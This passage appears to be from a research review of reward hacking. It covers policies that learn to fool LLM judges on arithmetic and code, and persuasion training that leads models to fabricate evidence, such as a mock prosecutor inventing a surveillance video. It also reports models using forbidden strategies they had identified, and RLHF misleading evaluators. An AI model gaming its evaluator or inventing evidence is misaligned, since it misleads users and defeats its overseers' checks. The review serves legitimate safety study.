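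Random error in the judge does not explain why the true score falls instead of leveling off. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the variance of quality. Then three quarters of every apparent gain is real, however hard one optimizes. Noise of this kind makes gains smaller than they look but never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the judge will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

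Bigger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work has extended the pattern to other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate proxy judge to blame. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the available data let a developer go. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

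$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the comparisons provide no more useful information, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Because logarithms grow slowly, a developer limited by data must square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, to get 41% more true gain. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the peak gain closely followed the predicted dependence on data.

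The same rise and fall appears with LLM judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini grading its answers against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell by about three points, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points.

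Yang and colleagues blame much of the problem on using the same criteria at every step. A policy that opens each answer with a bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" on every question, regardless of the answer's content. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the fall on science shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. A fixed target therefore seems to be part of the problem, but most of the fall remained.

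### Zhou's hidden answer key

In all these experiments, the "truth" is another model's judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out human raters' errors. If raters like invented statistics, a gold model trained on their choices will reward them too, and a policy that invents statistics will appear to have improved. Zhou's paper of July 2026 avoids this problem by using an answer key.

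The questions come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, so an answer can be checked by comparing two numbers. Zhou uses the answer key only to audit the results on 1,319 test questions, and never gives it to the policy or the judge. A run has two rounds of training. In each round, Qwen3-4B gives four answers to each of 128 questions, grades them itself, and trains on the results by DPO for at most 96 steps.

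Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate on the test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Since about four in five answers were wrong, most training pairs presumably contained two wrong answers, with no correct one to learn from.

The judge-truth gap is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected, so it cannot exceed $1 - s$, where $s$ is the policy's accuracy. Averaged over three runs, the gap grew from 52 points to 74, and the limit was 80. Zhou also reports false-positive rates for a smaller audit of 128 questions, again averaged over three runs, where the policy was slightly more accurate. After training, the policy answered 70% of these questions wrong and the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers, so about 62% of all answers were wrong but accepted. Subtracting the correct answers that the judge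 rejected, about one point, leaves a gap of 61 points.

Zhou presents the limit as a falsifiable prediction, which is a little generous, because it is arithmetic and would hold for a judge that flipped coins. What an experiment can show is how close the gap gets to the limit. On the same 128 questions, it got close at every model size, with each model acting as both policy and judge:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | False-positive rate before | Gap after | Limit on the gap |
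|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The 8B model's result is the most worrying. It was the hardest of the four judges to fool at the start, when it accepted 44% of wrong answers. Its gap of 0.62, out of a possible 0.67, means that it ended up accepting at least 93%. A developer who had tested the judges beforehand and picked the one with the fewest false positives would have chosen this model.

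### Ruling out other explanations

Zhou tested whether this kind of training inflates a judge's scores whatever the policy is rewarded for by running the same algorithm with the answer key choosing the pairs. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the inflation did not appear, so the judge was responsible. But 3 points is a small gain for a perfect reward, so the model could hardly have learned much arithmetic from this training in any case. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the judge than it seems, and the rise in the pass rate is better evidence.

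A model that grades itself might also be a special case, because it could be responding to quirks in its own wording that would not sway other judges. Zhou gave the answers to judges from other developers, which had played no part in the training. Llama's acceptance rate on wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77% of the errors. In one run, there were 255 questions on which Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted the policy's wrong answer only after training. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the answer it gave before training. So the policy had learned something that looks right to language models in general. Requiring all three to agree did not fix this, and training against all three at once made it worse. Still, Llama's rate rose by only 9 points, and these judges would have accepted much of the same material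 before training.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers a more independent check. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two small policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K against a range of judges, in 12 combinations. The judges were separate models that stayed frozen, and the policies wrote out their solutions in full. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on test questions never rose by more than 4 points.

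When the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, widening the gap between them from 24 points to 66. The most exploited judge, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, ended up accepting practically every answer, though only 2% were correct. With the best judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy held steady and acceptance rose by 11 or 12 points.

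The errors are ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but then adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the answer.

Wang also ran the control with an answer key. It raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5 points, so the judge was what had limited that policy. The key made no detectable difference for the smaller policy either. These accuracy figures count only each policy's single most probable answer. When answers were sampled at random instead, training with the judges did raise accuracy for a while, by 13 and 23 points in the two main cases, because the samples became concentrated on answers the policy already favored. A user who gets sampled answers would have noticed an improvement, at least early in the run. Training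 on the answer key had the same early effect.

### Picking the most convincing of sixteen

Zhou's last piece of evidence involves no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them, and Zhou ran the top-rated program against hidden unit tests (small automatic checks that it gives the right output). The judge-truth gap grew from 20 points with one program per problem to 58.8 points with the top-rated of 16, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

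Most of the growth in the gap is inevitable, because a judge that sees more programs is more likely to accept at least one. The unit test results are more informative. Judging one program at a time, this judge accepted about 88% of working programs and 45% of broken ones. If every problem were equally hard, choosing among the accepted programs should have raised the success rate from 27% to about 42%. The rate barely changed, probably because the problems varied so much in difficulty. When all 16 programs for a problem are broken, the judge can only pick the most convincing broken one, and when nearly all of them work, there is little left to gain.

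With a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, the gap on the same programs fell to 38 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was 72 points under lenient instructions and −11 under strict ones, so a fixed judge need not inflate its ratings. But under strict instructions Llama-3.1-8B also rejected about 90% of the working programs, which makes it a poor training target.

### Where the effect is weak or missing

Zhou's main experiment used conditions that favored a large gap. The policy's normal reasoning was off and it had to return a bare final answer with a short trace, so a model that can solve 93% of these problems got only 20% right. At 93% accuracy the gap could not have exceeded 7 points, and Zhou found only a small gap with reasoning on.

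One can reply that developers don't train models on problems the models have already mastered, and that accuracy drops again on harder problems. The coding experiment supports this, since the model had reasoning turned on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also supports it with a Google DeepMind experiment on competition-style mathematics. The policy could reason, but under a single weaker judge its reward still rose as its accuracy fell.

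Other results are harder to reconcile with this view. Zhou only partly reproduced the effect with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Zhou also repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and fell slightly in the other two. In the three runs where it rose, the false-positive rate went from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and many more answers hit the length limit. Zhou concludes that chance determines whether a run falls into this pattern under DPO. However, each run had two rounds of training, and the other two runs might have shown the same pattern with more.

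Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a reason why some flaws in a judge go unexploited. They studied cruder failures, in which a judge marks a response correct even though it contains no solution. Their judges do see the right answer, so the comparison with Zhou is loose. The policy almost never produced such responses by itself, so in 33 of their 36 main runs they introduced them during an earlier round of fine-tuning. Even so, the policy learned to exploit the judge in only 12 runs, all on problems it usually got wrong.

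What mattered was how many rewarded examples the policy came across. Lyu and colleagues call this the exposure of a pattern:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}$ the share of them that show the pattern, and FPR the judge's acceptance rate for it. In the main runs, no pattern took off with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern would reach that level if it made up 1% of responses and the judge accepted it 75% of the time. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take off. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six.

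The formula supports the pessimists more than the count of 12 in 36 suggests, because convincing errors occur without anyone planting them. Zhou's policy was wrong 80% of the time before training, and the judge already accepted at least 65% of those errors. At 256 responses per step, the judge would reward more than 130 errors in every step. These errors are a broad class rather than a single pattern, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. A policy may well miss an obscure bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, reports that when researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies found six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

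### Arguments that have no answer key

So "any fixed judge" is too strong. A better version is that a fixed judge will come to accept more wrong answers if it already accepts many, the policy is often wrong, and training goes on for long enough. The first two conditions are probably common for arguments about public policy, history or ethics. Anyone can catch Randy's mistake by adding up three numbers, but the corresponding mistake in an argument about rent control might be a made-up vacancy rate, which a judge can't check without access to the data.

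The gap can also be larger for arguments. In Zhou's experiment, $s$ is the share of correct answers. For a judge of arguments, it should be the share of *sound* arguments, which is lower because some correct conclusions rest on bad reasoning. If half of Zhou's correct answers rested on bad reasoning, the gap after training would be 84 points instead of 74.

Worse, nobody would notice the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that raised a judge's score from 23% to 80%, largely by copying wording that the judge favored. From the score alone, this looked the same as a real improvement. A developer with an answer key can stop at the peak of Gao's curve, but as Kenton and colleagues point out, without one there is no way to tell where the peak is.

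Researchers who study open-ended answers therefore use better judges as a stand-in for the truth, with mixed results. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which a weak judge ticked off the criteria it judged a policy's medical answers to meet. As training went on, the share of newly ticked criteria that stronger judges marked as wrongly ticked grew from 39% to 65%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges who graded by the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the model from before training. If the list left out things that matter, this could happen even when the training judge applied every criterion correctly.

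The best evidence against this view comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a dozen judges, and had three frontier models grade the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced, on average, 95% of the improvement that the best training judge did. Gemma cost 45 cents per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for one of the frontier judges. The trained models therefore improved under a fixed and imperfect judge, at least in the opinion of the frontier models. This doesn't contradict Gao's curve, which also rises at first, and the runs may have ended before the peak.

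But not all the cheap judges did so well. On the hard medical questions before training, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B each agreed with the frontier judges with an F1 score (a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best in the study, but the one trained with Qwen3-8B, which was in effect grading itself, finished worse than it started. Plesner and colleagues don't know why, and they could detect the difference only because they had frontier judges grade the finished policies.

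## What persuasion rewards do to accuracy and evidence

A persuasion reward pays the policy for moving a listener's belief, however good or bad the argument that moved it.

One view is that persuasion rewards encourage fabrication. Evidence persuades people, but real evidence is limited, while a policy can always invent more, and a listener who can't check will reward both alike. The opposing view is that persuasion rewards can teach better reasoning. A skeptical listener won't accept a bare assertion, so the policy has to learn to give reasons, expect objections and adapt. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, and add that training on correct answers may teach less, because a policy that has memorized the answers doesn't need to explain them.

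Studies of persuasion have an advantage over the experiments with arithmetic and code because a fact-checker can test an argument's premises as well as its conclusion.

### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

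The researchers built the reward by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change. They used these predictions for best-of-N sampling, a mild form of optimization. At each turn the persuading model wrote 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. As an alternative, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

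They tested both methods on two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, which they had previously tuned only for ordinary chat.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The accuracy figures come from a language model with web search, which rated each factual claim from 0 to 100. Claims above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

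The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It also led to about one extra inaccurate claim in every 45. Oddly, training on persuasive conversations to imitate them made the models more accurate. Many of those conversations were probably GPT-4o's, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more careful model.

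Persuasion and accuracy seem to diverge because of the amount of information. The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. However, across the persuasion strategies that the researchers put in the models' instructions, each extra claim was associated with only 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the added claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the reward model must have been selecting for something else too.

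False claims may be a byproduct of making many claims, and may not persuade people by themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims helped once they controlled for the total number of claims. If that is right, removing the false claims should make the model only slightly less persuasive. But the fabrication experiment is a weak test of whether lying works, because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little.

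Instructions to argue from facts and evidence reduced accuracy more than the reward model did. They cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

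The reward model improved the scores of the commercial models of the time by less, adding 0.63 points on average. Their replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

It is also unclear which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the reverse of Hackenburg's pattern among 835 Americans who read short political texts. They started with a Llama model that no longer refused to write persuasive text after being fine-tuned on conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning it further on persuasive arguments raised average attitude change by 73%, and subsequent preference optimization had no detectable further effect. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as this further fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to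 learn. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the more persuasive texts also contained more false claims.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

The next experiments use the audience's choices to train the policy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, saw two messages at a time and chose one. The policy then trained on the message that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

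The table gives the results for text feedback. GPT-4o, which could see the source material, flagged messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
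| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the policies were instructed to stay truthful. The inventions were often small. One product description did not mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained policy advertised the case as soft, flexible silicone. Another policy raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80.

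The paper's headline figures make the results sound worse than its table does. Its most striking number is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which means the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from Llama models trained by different methods.

The models that gained most from training did not always deceive most. Qwen's pitches sold hardly any better after training, but its rate of misrepresentation rose by 40% in relative terms. Llama's posts won more readers and became more accurate. El and Zou repeated all the experiments with a second simulated audience, described by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, by 18% and 19% on average, but the average change in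 election disinformation was zero. Rewarding a model for winning an audience therefore often produces some deception, but the kind and amount depend on the audience.

The simulated audience was a fair stand-in for people in the sales task. El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated figure.

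### Inventing evidence at the Old Bailey

Outside a controlled setting, it can be hard to tell whether a model made something up or drew on a fact the researchers didn't know. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game based on criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases comes with a fixed list of evidence. The policy plays the prosecutor and can read the list. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and receives only the charge and what the prosecutor tells it. Any witness, object or document the prosecutor mentions that appears in neither the charge nor the list is an invention.

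The prosecutor makes its case in three rounds, and after each one the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third round, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for writing in the right format. The instructions tell the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents, but nothing in the reward depends on honesty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to give little weight to circumstantial points and to demand compelling, specific proof.

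Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors for 100 steps of reinforcement learning and tested them on 100 cases not used in training. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. A juror who began at 10% therefore finished at 96% on average, across cases with both strong and weak evidence. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six.

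In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note found in a back room and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the collection of cases ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

The stubborn juror increased fabrication. By the end of training, 73% of the smaller model's games with the neutral juror contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all of its games with the stubborn one. This weakens the hope that skeptical listeners force a policy to reason better. A juror who holds out for specific proof rewards the prosecutor for supplying it, and the prosecutor can invent it when the real evidence contains none.

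The habit also spread to games the policies had not trained on, in which a seller promotes a house or a nutritionist gives advice. The larger model's count of fabricated claims more than doubled in these games.

The strongest reason for caution is that the juror is instructed that the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror who believes this has no reason to question a surveillance video. The game therefore shows what happens when a listener trusts the policy completely. Real listeners are more suspicious, although many have no better way to check the evidence.

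Wei and colleagues also used a model to count the fabrications. This auditor was the same Qwen model that played the juror, but it was given the evidence list. The juror evidently failed more because it lacked that list than because it lacked ability. Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, but the sample included no games by the prosecutors trained on belief shift alone, which fabricate the most.

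### Which strategies pay

To find out what the reward favors, Wei and colleagues labeled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as aligned, such as logical appeals and expert endorsement. The other 11 are misaligned, and either distort the facts or coerce the listener. "Belief coercion", for example, means telling the juror what probability or verdict to arrive at. For each strategy $k$ they calculated

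$$r_k = \operatorname{Corr}\big(x_{ik} - a_{c(i)} - b_{g(i)},\;\; y_i - a'_{c(i)} - b'_{g(i)}\big)$$

$x_{ik}$ is 1 if game $i$ contains strategy $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ is the juror's final belief in guilt. The $a$ terms remove the average effect of the model and prompt used in that game, and the $b$ terms remove the effect of the case, since some defendants are easier to convict. A positive $r_k$ means the juror tended to end up more certain of guilt in games with strategy $k$ than in otherwise comparable games without it.

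Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies with the highest correlations, and their use also grew most in training. But logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point) had positive correlations too. This suggests that the reward favors any strategy that works, rather than bad arguments in particular, and that the policy drifts towards whichever strategies are easiest for it. The correlations can't establish that the strategies caused the persuasion, because games with more argument may contain more of every strategy. The "aligned" label is also generous, since it covers time pressure and appeals to the listener's existing beliefs.

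### Lying or failing to notice

When a prosecutor model invents a note, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model "knows" the note is not in evidence, and hallucination if it fails to register that the note is missing. To tell these apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training and asked the model whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one version, they showed it the case and the evidence. In the other, they returned it to the point in the trial just before it made the claim and had the court ask.

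Claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false, which fits with the prosecutors' inventions becoming more blatant. But when the model checked claims, its later versions accepted more fabrications as true, and every version accepted more inside the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication happens because the model fails to recognize that a claim is false, and that training makes this failure worse.

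The in-trial version can't really separate the two explanations, because a lying prosecutor would also tell the court that its claim was true. The direct question is better evidence, but every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would produce the same pattern.

### Remedies and their cost

Wei and colleagues tried four remedies against the stubborn juror. The first listed the allowed and forbidden strategies in the prompt. The second fine-tuned the prosecutor, before reinforcement learning, on 614 clean demonstrations (games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy). The third subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. The fourth trained the prosecutor to recognize fabricated claims. The table shows the change in misaligned strategies per game for the first three, alone and combined.

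| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| List, and demonstrations by the model itself | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| List, and demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| List and penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| List, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

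Without a penalty, the improvements in the first three rows faded soon after reinforcement learning began. The prosecutors went back to forbidden strategies, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In some games, the prosecutor correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument to the juror.

The penalty held up better because it changed the policy's reward. A forbidden strategy now increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. But most of the reduction was in coercion. Distortion of the facts, which is what makes premises false, was harder to remove. This may be partly because the auditor penalizes each type of strategy only once per game, however often it occurs, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent more without further penalty.

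The penalty also limited how much more persuasive the prosecutors became. With the list and penalty, their effect on the juror grew by 27% and 26% over training, compared with about 76% and 132% for prosecutors trained with the plain prompt and no penalty. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised the gains to 31% and 48.5%. The prosecutors' balance of persuasion and alignment was then comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

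Some of this drop in persuasion is presumably desirable. If the evidence against a defendant is thin, a juror should stay unconvinced, and a prosecutor that can win only by inventing a witness should lose. A belief-shift metric still scores that loss as a failure.

Another worry about the penalty is that the auditor is also a learned judge. The same Qwen model acts as the juror, applies the penalty and measures the final result, so a policy that had learned to hide its fabrications from this model would appear to have stopped fabricating. The students' review is somewhat reassuring because half of the prosecutors it covered had trained with the penalty, though only for 100 steps.

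Prosecutors trained to spot fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned strategies they used per game barely changed. The penalty reduced the number of these strategies without making prosecutors much better at detecting fabrications. If prosecutors invented evidence mainly because they couldn't tell it was invented, the detection training should have helped a good deal, so the reward looks like the more important cause.

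### The case for better reasoning

Researchers trying to build better persuaders report more encouraging changes. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 3-billion-parameter models to persuade another language model on controversial topics. The reward is the fraction of the listener's remaining gap to full agreement that an argument closes, so raising agreement from 0.2 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.5. The model being trained also receives a list of likely objections and an estimate of how strongly the listener holds each one.

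After training, the policy was more likely to look for common ground, concede points and rebut objections before the listener raised them. It relied less on rhetoric and authority and slightly more on evidence. These changes match what the optimists would predict, but GPT-4o only counted the appeals to evidence and did not check them. A prosecutor in the Old Bailey game who invented six exhibits would also score well for use of evidence. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because policies trained with it but without the list of objections increasingly repeated themselves.

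*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the source of the Old Bailey game, describes similar improvements. Policies trained against a variety of simulated listeners changed beliefs more than policies trained only against ideally rational ones. Case studies suggested that they did this by stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully. Case studies can't establish how often the policies argued this way, or how often they also made things up.

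Other work measures only how far beliefs move. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a small model much more persuasive and that the gain carried over to listener models it had not trained against. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer for a reward based on the listener model's internal probabilities after each turn. Transfer suggests that the policies learned something general about persuasion, but not that they learned to reason, because made-up evidence would work on a new listener too.

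Persuasion training doesn't necessarily damage a model's general knowledge. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), the scores of three models trained by preference optimization changed by at most 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, a model can know the facts and still base its arguments on other claims.

### Strategies bred to win debates

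The most direct comparison of persuasion and truth as training targets is Reedi and colleagues' experiment, which evolved debaters' instructions without changing the models' weights. Two copies of a Qwen2.5 model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A third copy, which had not read the story, picked the answer that seemed right. The researchers began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the worse half and had a model write new variants of the rest.

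In the persuasion condition, a strategy rose in the rankings by winning debates, whichever answer it defended. In the truth condition, the researchers ranked pairs of strategies by how often the judge reached the correct answer. They then measured the generalization gap, which is the difference between the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution and its accuracy on new ones. A large gap means that the strategies worked mainly on the old questions.

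| Questions | Model size | Gap when evolved for persuasion | Gap when evolved for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 billion | −2.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 | 72 billion | −7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 7 billion | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 32 billion | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| 100 | 72 billion | −0.4 points | 2.8 points |

The paper's headline advantage of 13.94 points comes from the top row, where the researchers evolved strategies on three questions and tested them on another three. Little of that advantage remains with 100 questions. Strategies that left the judge guessing would also have no gap, so a small gap doesn't by itself show a good result. But Reedi and colleagues report that the persuasive strategies often matched or beat the truthful ones on new questions, so guessing is not the explanation here. Besides having different goals, the two conditions gave different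 instructions to the model that wrote new variants, telling it to make them persuasive in one and truth-seeking in the other.

The experiment did not measure whether the debaters' claims were true. In the run with 100 questions and the smallest model, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive strategies overtook them in the last two. The deceptive strategies started from instructions such as "You invent data" and "You lie". Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

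### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the two sides measure different things. The pessimists count false claims, while the optimists look at rebuttals, exam scores and a judge's verdicts. A policy could learn to anticipate objections, maintain its exam score and help a judge answer reading-comprehension questions, yet still invent a witness when it lacked one.

The listener's ability to check claims also matters. Wei's juror couldn't see the evidence and was told to believe what it heard, and fabrication increased sixfold. El and Zou's audience couldn't see the product descriptions or news articles, and the increases were smaller and less regular. Hackenburg's participants could draw on their own knowledge of British politics, and an instruction to fabricate brought no detectable benefit. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might reduce the problem for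 this reason. But people can be poor checkers too, and Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their evaluators.

Reedi's judge couldn't check anything either, but unlike Wei's, it heard from an opponent who had read the same story and stood to gain by exposing made-up claims. Khan and colleagues (2024) also had two sides arguing, and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers.

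The pressure to persuade also varied across the studies. Hackenburg chose among 12 or 20 replies from an unchanged model, El and Zou made one training pass over the preferred messages, and Wei ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The damage to accuracy increased in roughly that order, as we would expect from Gao's curves, but the studies differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence.

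Wei's prosecutor always had to argue for guilt. In a weak case it would soon run out of true evidence, and inventing more was then one of the few ways left to earn a higher reward. Reedi's debaters defended the right answer in half of their debates, and in those they could win by quoting the story.

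## The dispute over whether training on human preferences teaches models to mislead

It isn't very surprising when a policy trained on a persuasion reward invents witnesses. Most commercial chatbots were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a more innocent-looking reward. The reward comes from a reward model, a judge fitted to people's choices between answers. People are supposed to choose the better answer, but if they often choose the more convincing one instead, RLHF also partly rewards persuasion.

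The study most often cited for this worry is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It reported that RLHF left two models no more accurate but made their wrong answers much harder for people to catch. In December 2025, three researchers who had tried to build on the work argued that bugs in the code explained much of the result.

### The two tasks and their rewards

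Wen and colleagues trained policies on an automatic reward that stood in for a person in a hurry. They then measured separately whether the policies' answers were correct and whether such a person approved of them.

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The policy chooses between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and writes an argument for its choice. One version of the reward model is trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' replies.

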